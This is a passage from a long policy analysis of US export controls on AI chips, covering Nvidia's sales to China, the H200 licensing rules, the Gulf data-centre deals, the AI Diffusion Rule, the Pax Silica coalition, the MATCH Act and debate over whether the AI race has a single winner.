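Patel doubted that models would be tied so closely to particular chips. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and engineers could adapt a Chinese model to Nvidia's hardware. He also argued that Huawei would have to compete abroad with chips from much better factories. Huang said that moving a model takes a lot of work, and that buyers in poorer countries would want something that worked out of the box. He also said that transistors had improved by only about 75 per cent between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and that most of the gain in performance came from design and software. Huawei can improve those too, although Huang said Nvidia is better at them than anyone else.

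In the interview, Huang gave no example of a country that had chosen its chips because of a model. He presented his fear as a prediction that could be checked in a few years, when American companies try to sell in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia.

### How much the companies would accept

Huang told Patel that "nobody's advocating all or nothing", and that America should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from December 2025, proposes rules based on a similar view. The United States would ban all chip sales to foreign organisations that threaten its security, such as those on the Entity List or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Other Chinese firms could order any chip a fixed time after its release, such as six or 12 months. The government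 would take no share of the revenue and would not require tracking technology in every chip, but it could require buyers in countries of concern to switch on voluntary location checks as a condition of a licence.

The 12-month waiting period would by now have opened sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to most Chinese buyers, since Nvidia was already shipping them in large numbers in 2025. The AI Overwatch Act would ban those chips. A list of military buyers also would not block sales to civilian labs whose models the military later uses, and Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models.

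ITIF does support strict controls on the machines that make chips. It wrote in May 2025 that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish", and Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, made the same point to Huang. A chip factory needs a limited number of large machines, which are easier to track than millions of chips. But ITIF admits that the companies that make the machines lose sales too. In effect, it argues that some companies should give up Chinese business so that others can keep it.

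In the same paper, ITIF objected to the ban on the H20 and described the chip as comparable to the H100. This is roughly true of its memory, but the H20's total processing performance is only about 15 per cent of the H100's, which makes the case for selling it stronger than ITIF suggested.

### Huang before Congress

In November 2026 Huang resigned amid a scandal over his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang returned 11 days later, after President Trump intervened. While he was away, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China, although it had permission to ship it there.

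In written remarks to House members on 1 December, quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Huang argued that a ban on all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry. He accepted that national security required some boundaries, and wanted American companies to compete within them.

Two days later, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he repeated that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology and that America should have the best chips first. But he did not ask to sell to China, and wrote that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply.

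Huang also changed his account of smuggling. In May 2025 he told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling* (2026). At the hearing, he told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his statement he said no company could stop this alone. Nvidia has begun requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

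Huang may have avoided asking for more sales to China for tactical reasons, since the hearing was hostile and he withdrew none of his economic argument. His admissions about smuggling weaken the market case more, because that case assumes that companies know their customers. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (2026) also reports his remark that Nvidia had taken "a couple of years" to realise that a chip company's goal was to comply fully with the law. Scott had opened the hearing by asking whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

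### What selling secures if China builds its own chips anyway

In April, Patel told Huang that he seemed to be saying two things at once: that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete, because its chips were better, and that China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people who can't get the better product take the one they can get. That is a consistent account of what buyers do, but it doesn't settle how much Chinese labs lose by using the worse product. If switching to Huawei is as hard as Huang says, a ban sets the labs back during the years they spend switching, which is what Amodei wants. If switching is easy, a ban harms them less, but selling to them also does little to keep them as customers.

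Selling chips to China also cannot make it dependent on them if its government refuses to be. China set up the first of its large national chip funds in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips, and ITIF concedes that China will not rely on American chips forever. In January 2026, after American licences had been approved, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were not permitted, according to CSIS. Beijing later let a few companies import some, while steering others towards Chinese chips. The Korea Times reports that Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer who would first hook China and then have power over it. Amodei answers that the Chinese cannot be hooked, and that the chips would only help them through the years it takes to build their own industry.

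Nvidia would still earn money in the meantime, and each H200 that China lets in is a sale Huawei loses. But Beijing decides how many to let in, so it can admit enough to help its best labs through a shortage and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. If it did, American sales would add to China's compute and do little to slow its chip industry.

The market argument is much stronger in countries that have no plans to replace American chips. Buyers in Brazil or India will probably choose whichever system works, arrives on time and has the most software, and developers there who start with Nvidia face no government pressure to switch. Huang made this argument against the worldwide limits of the AI Diffusion Rule, which he called "exactly wrong for America".

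## The case for selling abroad on the government's terms

President Trump's administration shares Huang's aim of a world that builds on American chips, but its officials, rather than Nvidia, decide which foreign buyers may have which chips. They also set conditions and, in one case, take a quarter of the price. In return for allowing sales, they want foreign customers who rely on the American technology stack (US chips, software, cloud services and models), money for the Treasury, and concessions from other governments.

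David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, based his case on competition for third countries. At an event in Saudi Arabia in May 2025, he said that the United States needed its friends "to want to build on our tech". William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, compares this to the debate over encryption software in the late 1990s, when people argued that it was better for countries determined to buy encryption to buy it from Americans.

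Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, applied similar reasoning to China itself. When the administration reversed its H20 ban in July 2025, he told CNBC that China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chips, only enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended sales of the H200 more cautiously. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), he said selling it "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

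Lutnick's plan requires selling a chip that Chinese firms prefer to Huawei's but that is too weak to help China much. As Huawei's chips improve, the chip sold to China has to improve too. Five months after Lutnick's remark, Trump approved the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance of the H20.

### How the H200 arrangement works

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips, with 25 per cent going to the government. BIS put the policy into its rules on 15 January 2026. The rules limit total processing performance (TPP) to 21,000 and memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second. Both limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, the strongest chip BIS named, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

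The case-by-case review covers only chips exported from the United States. If Nvidia shipped an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, the old presumption of denial would apply, so the chip has to pass through America first. There, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample from each shipment to check that the chips are no stronger than stated in the licence application. The detour also lets customs officers collect a 25 per cent import tariff, as The Vanguard USA (2026) explains. Trump had first presented the payment as a fee on the sales.

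The seller must also show that the sale won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need, and that China will receive no more than half as much of that product as American customers have. BIS compares the two amounts in TPP, counting everything delivered since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had delivered two million H200s to American customers, it could send China one million. The cap is therefore large for an old chip that sold well, though it stops growing once American buyers move to newer models. It also excludes the chips that China makes, smuggles or rents, unlike Moolenaar's proposed limit on China's total compute.

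The seller must also confirm that no military user will get the chips or rent time on them, and list the Chinese firms that will use them remotely. A buyer that runs a cloud service must promise not to share models trained on the chips with anyone outside the licence without permission from BIS. This promise is awkward for a company like Alibaba, which rents out computing power and also publishes many of its models for anyone to download.

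### What the Commerce Department approved

Licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish the licence applications for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee also says some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling.

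The approvals ran from December 2025 to 11 May 2026 and covered H200s and MI325Xs. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. Being on the Pentagon's list does not in itself bar a company from buying chips, because BIS uses its own definition of a military user. The approvals may therefore have complied with the rule, in which case the rule allows large sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

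Even if every approved chip were an H200, 879,000 of them would match the processing performance of about 1.16 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips. That is nearly six years of Huawei's output at the rate the Commerce Department projected for 2025, or about 20 months at the highest outside estimate. A sale of that size would have done much more than keep Chinese developers familiar with American tools.

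But few of the chips arrived. None had shipped by May, and Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small. Deliveries then picked up, judging by Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the quarter to 25 October, which came from the chip family that includes the H200. Financial Express (2026) reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped shipping and has not explained why.

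### Exporting whole AI systems

For countries other than China, the administration wants to sell complete systems instead of chips alone. Trump ordered this in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October. Companies form groups to supply all the hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and industry-specific applications a foreign buyer needs. The International Trade Administration quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, as saying the programme would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure was "built on American technology, standards, and values".

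Groups submitted 78 packages by the end of June 2026. In November the department selected 33, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American officials abroad will now offer these packages to foreign buyers. The selected groups may also get federal financing and faster review of their export licences, but selection does not come with a contract. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply once they have a specific foreign deal, and they then need to supply only the parts the deal requires.

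In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil (2026) object that the government may only endorse deals that companies would have made anyway, and they urge officials to treat the program as economic statecraft instead. CNAS (2025) similarly wants public money to go to strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver on its own. A cheap federal loan merely subsidises the sale if a ministry already planned to buy Microsoft's cloud service, but it changes which technology the country builds on if the ministry was about to sign with Huawei. Officials will struggle to tell these cases apart, because every company has a reason to say that the loan was decisive. The route for specific deals should help a little, since officials can ask to see the rival bid.

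### The Gulf deals

The largest sales on the government's terms are in the Gulf. When Trump visited in May 2025, he and the UAE's president unveiled a data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi, planned to start at one gigawatt and grow to five. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, would build it with American partners under an agreement between the two governments (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

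The licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of the yearly share that Reuters had described.

Construction has also covered only a small part of the plan. In August 2026 an executive at Khazna, the company building the campus, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and being fitted with equipment, and that customers would get the space before the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). The two buildings would provide 4 per cent of the campus's planned power capacity. If each Blackwell-generation chip needs about two kilowatts, including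 cooling and networking, they could hold roughly 100,000 chips. In October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) described everything beyond the first gigawatt as still on paper. There is even less public information about deliveries to Saudi Arabia.

War has since changed the plan. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named the new campus as a target. By September the UAE was replacing the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Splitting up the chips makes them harder to destroy but less useful for training large models. The United States now has valuable equipment within range of Iranian missiles, much of it owned by American companies.

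Reinsch thinks the Gulf policy is right in principle but that the administration has picked the wrong countries. He writes that people who enforce export controls regard both Saudi Arabia and the UAE as "notorious sieves" and expect chips sent there to end up in Russia or China. The risk is smaller than if the chips went to local dealers, because American companies will run most of the capacity. The risk remains for the chips that G42 and Humain buy themselves, and the presumption of approval for the UAE makes those sales harder to refuse.

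Sacks's warning that refused buyers will turn to China is also weak, because Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for China itself. A Gulf state that wanted half a million advanced chips in 2026 could not have bought them from a Chinese supplier. American refusals to sell encryption software achieved little in the 1990s because foreigners could copy the software at no cost, but Huawei has to manufacture every chip it sells. The warning will become more convincing as Huawei's output grows.

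### Chips as a bargaining counter

The administration has also used access to chips in its dealings with Beijing. The clearest case is the H20, whose return to the Chinese market Lutnick linked to China's supply of rare-earth magnets. Trade talks also seem to have affected how strictly Washington enforced its controls. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick had been reluctant to anger Beijing during negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips.

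Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the new rule on remote access took effect. China's commerce ministry had already promised countermeasures against the rule without saying what they would be. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an account from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says Trump had put off tougher limits and told reporters he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested to Fox News that China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

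The meeting lasted about an hour and apparently settled nothing about chips, which did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official account. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and Xi said the countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve. He also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The countermeasures had not appeared by then. The countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. BIS stops taking comments on the rule nine days later, so Beijing can wait and use the renewal of the truce to press for changes.

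*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, objects to the whole approach. It argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both made the mistake of treating chips as a prize, which Biden restricted and Trump traded. Smuggling weakens the restrictions, Chinese labs get more out of each chip through better algorithms, and the countries that spread AI widely through their economies may gain more than those with the best model. Chatham House would prefer that the US and its allies jointly control several things at once, including who can rent large amounts of compute and who can use the strongest models.

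These points show that chips will not remain a chokepoint forever. But access to them only has to be valuable when Washington trades it, and if its value is falling, that is a reason to trade it soon. A more serious problem is that the Chinese companies that want the chips are not the ones negotiating. They applied for 3.4 million, but the Chinese government negotiates, and it has kept most of the approved H200s out. Washington can't get much for chips that the Chinese government is willing to do without. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy.

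### Revenue, leverage and security together

The 25 per cent tariff would raise little money relative to federal spending. If it had applied to all of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in China in its latest quarter, the Treasury would have received $600 million, enough to cover about 45 minutes of federal spending. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the tariff on all 879,000 approved chips would raise about $5.5 billion, enough for roughly seven hours. So little revenue is a poor reason to accept a security risk, although it does give the government its own stake in approving sales.

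The tariff also works against Lutnick's plan. If Nvidia passes it on in full, a $25,000 chip costs the Chinese buyer $31,250, and Huawei can charge more or win more orders. The customer checks and lists of remote users also make American chips more trouble to buy. Each of these measures may be a sensible safeguard, but together they make Chinese developers less likely to stay with Nvidia.

Leverage conflicts with the other two aims. To use chips as a threat, Washington must be willing to stop selling them, and stopping would lose revenue and encourage customers not to depend on American supply. To use them as a reward, it must hand over compute that it cannot take back. It could still withhold software updates, repairs and newer chips, which matter more to a buyer with no domestic supplier. The aims therefore conflict less in the Gulf, where buyers pay full price, let American companies run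 most of the data centres and have no chip industry to protect.

Congress may soon decide which chips the president can still offer China. If the Blackwell ban in the defence bill lasts only 18 months, it could expire before the date Trump has suggested for selling those chips. A permanent ban would leave him with the H200 to offer.

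## The case for sharing chips by agreement among allies

Under the Trump administration's licences, officials in Washington set the terms for foreign buyers. Others would instead base access on an agreement among allies. Countries that accept common security rules would get American chips freely, most others would get limited amounts, and rivals would get none. Allies would also refuse to sell rivals their own products, such as Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, so that rivals could not easily make substitutes for American chips. An ally would give up some Chinese business and get a secure supply of American chips in return.

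### Amodei's entente

Amodei proposed a version of this, which he called an "entente" (a loose alliance), in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to become militarily stronger, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the same offer was better for them than competing.

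Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. India made that promise, then used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to produce the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A sharing scheme therefore needs a way to check how members use the technology, and his essay does not describe one. The offer also loses its appeal if outsiders can get AI that is nearly as good from China.

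### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration published a much more detailed plan of this type a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement depending on the buyer's country. The Trump administration never enforced it.

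Eighteen allies were almost exempt: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. BIS chose places whose governments had measures to stop diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The group included every ally that holds an important chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence once they had certified that they would neither pass them on nor rent outsiders enough computing power to train a leading model. A company had to be both located and headquartered in one of these places, so a Polish company could not use the exemption for a data centre in Germany.

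The presumption of denial stayed in place for China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell into a middle group with limits on quantity. This group included Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland.

BIS also restricted the export of model weights, the parameters a developer obtains by training. Someone who steals them gets the model without needing the chips that trained it. The restriction covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Officials would have presumed denial of license applications for the middle group. But BIS added no limits on using a model over the internet, so a Polish company could still have used the strongest American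 models that way.

### What a middle-group country could buy

Poland's buyers, for example, could together have received licences for chips totalling 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. BIS would have presumed approval until the total reached that cap and then refused further applications. The cap equals about 49,900 H100s, or 21,900 of the newer B200s. At two kilowatts a chip, the B200s would have filled a 44-megawatt data centre, less than half the capacity of one of the two buildings nearing completion in Abu Dhabi. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had 100,000 H100s at a single American site when BIS published the rule.

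Poland could have trained a model at the size BIS considered dangerous, but only by giving one project its whole allowance of chips. A single cluster of those chips, running at a third of peak speed, would have needed about ten weeks to perform the required 10²⁶ operations. BIS intended Poland's group of countries to develop models "short of the frontier", and in practice banks, universities and cloud companies would have shared the chips.

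Two provisions loosened the limit. BIS could double a country's cap if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Each customer could also receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the cap.

### Terms for large operators

A data-centre company could get far more chips by becoming a validated end user, meaning a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance. By 2027 a company with the national form of this status could have had 5.06 billion TPP in each country where it was approved. That is about 140,000 B200s, more than six times the country's ordinary cap, and several such companies could operate in the same country. BIS set the allowance at roughly the size of the cluster that leading developers would have needed a year earlier.

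To qualify, the chips' owner had to follow BIS's security guidelines and disclose any dealings with governments or militaries in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Officials from several departments would review the application. Any other company operating the chips also needed approval.

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a universal status that covered their data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the exempt countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million B200s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, three times as many as all Polish buyers together could have bought under the ordinary cap.

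The cap mattered mainly to buyers who had not gone through vetting, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said it hoped the caps would encourage them to do so. The best feature of the design is that a country that wanted more chips could get them by accepting more supervision. But the design also favoured American cloud companies, which already had the most chips and so would have been able to place the most under the 7 per cent limit.

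### Objections from the middle group

The rule divided the European Union, leaving 17 of its 27 members in the middle group even though goods move freely between all of them. The European Commission objected immediately, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland had particular reason to complain, since it belongs to NATO and spends a larger share of its income on defence than the United States does. BIS published its two tests but no assessment of each country, so Portugal could not tell why it had been treated differently from Spain, which passed.

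Defenders of the rule could reply that Poland had several ways to get more chips. That answers a complaint about quantity, but it is less help to a government that wants to control its own AI infrastructure, because most of the large data centres would have belonged to foreign companies or to local ones that Washington supervised.

The caps might still have suited some small countries better than the present system. In 2025 the UAE, another middle-group country, obtained a licence for one company, G42, to buy about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the three-year cap for the whole country. Few governments have the money and influence to bargain like that. Under the Diffusion Rule, the others would at least have known how much they could buy and that officials would presume approval.

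### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has since formed a coalition of its own, Pax Silica, under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. It covers the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026), officials from the UAE, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, the UK, Israel and Australia attended its first meeting in Washington in December 2025. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 participants as of the following June, including the EU, Germany, India, Argentina and Kazakhstan, but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the strongest chips.

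Participants promise to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, rely on trusted suppliers and cooperate in enforcing their own rules. The rewards are modest so far. An Emirati minister said that trusted status would speed up American security screening of his country's investments. Helberg has announced a "Pax Pass" for faster handling of members' AI cargo through Panama. In June, ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) described the alliance as based on declarations of principle.

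On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed another declaration in San Francisco. They agreed to set up working groups, with five proposed on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and AI security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not sign.

None of this gives members a right to buy chips. Singapore signed in San Francisco, and four days later BIS's new rule required licences for advanced chips going there. The UAE also signed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) explains that in August BIS moved the country into group A:5 with America's close allies, citing its support for American military operations. AI chip exports there still need a licence, although officials will presume approval.

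Unlike Amodei's entente, Pax Silica includes Qatar and the UAE, which are monarchies without competitive national elections. Helberg calls it a "coalition of capabilities", and the Gulf states offer money, energy and land. In his 2026 essay, Amodei warns that undemocratic governments hosting large data centres could seize the chips, though he considers them a smaller danger than China. Choosing members for what they can supply does not remove that danger.

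### Why Washington needs the toolmakers' governments

If China could buy the best chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, denying it American chips would work only until its factories caught up. ASML's most advanced scanners, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, have never gone to China. The Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers turned to the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. They can make advanced chips such as Huawei's Ascend on these machines by exposing each wafer several times, though this costs more and produces more defects.

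The traditional forum for agreeing on controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot do much about this. It has 42 members, including Russia, and adds items only by consensus. Its founding document also rules out controls aimed at particular countries. Allied governments therefore have to use their own laws, and CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that these laws do not reach as far as American ones.

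| Legal power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require licences for listed machines | Yes | Yes, used for chipmaking tools since 2023 | Yes, used for 23 types of tool since 2023 |
| Block sales to named companies | Yes, including Chinese chipmakers | Only through sanctions | Only for links to weapons of mass destruction or some military uses |
| Stop citizens from helping advanced chip factories in China | Yes | No | No |
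| Control goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No | No |

These gaps have practical effects. When Japan tightened licences in 2019 for some chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea, Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which the rule did not cover. After October 2022 the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials could no longer service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

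Governments also need to be willing to use their powers. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced new controls in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce them until July and the Netherlands did not until September. Chinese firms stocked up in the meantime. In June and July 2023 they imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

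### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would give American officials 150 days after it became law, and up to 90 more in some circumstances, to persuade allied supplier countries to close these gaps by adopting equivalent controls. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to the foreign companies' machines. If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, the first deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the extended one in late August, which would give Chinese chipmakers time to stock up again.

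Washington already claims most of the power it would need. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any chip made with American technology, as practically all do. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls. The MATCH Act would make BIS use this power against the two countries if talks failed. The United States also has practical leverage over ASML, whose San Diego subsidiary makes the light sources for its scanners.

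Lawmakers have softened the bill since they introduced it in April 2026. The first version would have banned sales to all of China of immersion scanners, which are the more advanced DUV scanners, and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep channels into very cold wafers. It would also have restricted all the factories of five named Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Supporters wanted to stop companies from buying machines for an older factory and moving them to an advanced one. Within weeks, the House committee handling the bill had dropped the ban on etching tools and narrowed many of the company restrictions to factories that already could not use American tools, according to a Reuters report relayed in Global Times' *US to reportedly ‘scale back’ bill restricting chipmaking equipment sales to China*.

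The latest change concerns repairs, software updates and spare parts for machines already in China. The Senate bill would have required licences for this work and told officials to refuse them. In the final version, Eastland reports, companies will need American permission to service restricted machines but will not face an outright ban. ASML may keep much of this business if officials judge applications case by case, but a presumption of denial would in effect be a ban. Servicing is especially important because machines that Chinese factories have stockpiled still need parts and updates.

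### The Dutch objection

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the Act from passing, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML could lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in service revenue, and IO+ estimates that as much as $9 billion in total sales is at risk. Under decrees issued this year, China could also severely punish a foreign company for dropping a Chinese contract because of another country's sanctions, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese rules.

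Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, answers that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway. American toolmakers also have a fair complaint, because they have lost Chinese business that ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep. Some critics warn that if servicing were frozen, Chinese engineers would take the scanners apart and copy them. The engineers can already do that, but they cannot make chips with a machine they have dismantled.

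Critics in the Netherlands also ask why Dutch companies should give up sales while Nvidia gets permission to sell H200s to China and the American government takes a quarter of the price. Supporters of the MATCH Act can say that a scanner makes chips for many years, whereas a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power. But the 879,000 chips BIS approved for China had far more computing power than a year's output from the factories Washington wants The Hague to restrict. Beijing let few of them in, but the Dutch can still fairly call the two policies inconsistent.

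## Whether AI is a contest only one side can win

How much trade the United States should give up to keep chips from China, and how much it can fairly ask the Dutch to give up, depends on whether AI is a contest only one side can win. If one country will win for good, almost any sacrifice is worth making, but if both can gain, refusing a sale achieves less and the lost trade is a real cost.

### What winning would mean

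At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott said that, whatever people called China, "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". President Trump had said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott added that losing was not an option, but he did not say what would count as winning.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the theory behind such remarks to three ideas that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT. The first was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was close. The second was that it would arrive suddenly, and the third was that whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to make their dominance permanent. Like Amodei's case for hurrying, the theory depends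 on AI speeding up its own development.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a former technology executive who worked in China for many years and is now at the Asia Society, disagrees that only one side can win at AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he argues that a very intelligent system would still need data, tools and slow physical experiments to discover anything new. His host, James Lindsay, compared AI to electricity, which transformed many countries without any of them winning it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that only a race to a fixed benchmark has a clear finish line and a single winner, and that the lead in those races changes monthly. A contest to innovate has many winners, and a contest to attract users and developers never ends.

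Susan Thornton, who ran East Asia policy at the State Department, and Paul Triolo made a similar case in a 2025 Open to Debate event, *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* Thornton called the competition economic and said that treating it as a zero-sum game "not only will not work, it is dangerous". She did accept the 2019 ban on selling China the most advanced chipmaking scanners, because it was narrow and China understood the reason for it.

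Chinese officials say much the same. In June 2026 the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). In August her colleague Lin Jian asked all sides to "abandon the zero-sum mentality", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). He was responding to a report that Washington would tell the countries in its AI partnership not to join similar initiatives. China is promoting its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and a rule against joining both would make membership a zero-sum contest, whether or not AI itself is one.

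These statements are convenient for China, which is behind on chips and would benefit most if the United States stopped trying to stay ahead. They are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think. But American claims that there must be a winner are also convenient for companies that want protection and politicians who want a cause.

### Gains and gaps

In a zero-sum exchange, one side gains only what the other loses. Selling chips to China is not zero-sum in money terms, because Nvidia earns a profit and the Chinese buyer gets something it values more than the price. Someone can accept this and still oppose the sale because they think a rival country gains more than their own.

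The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*:

U = V − k(W − V)

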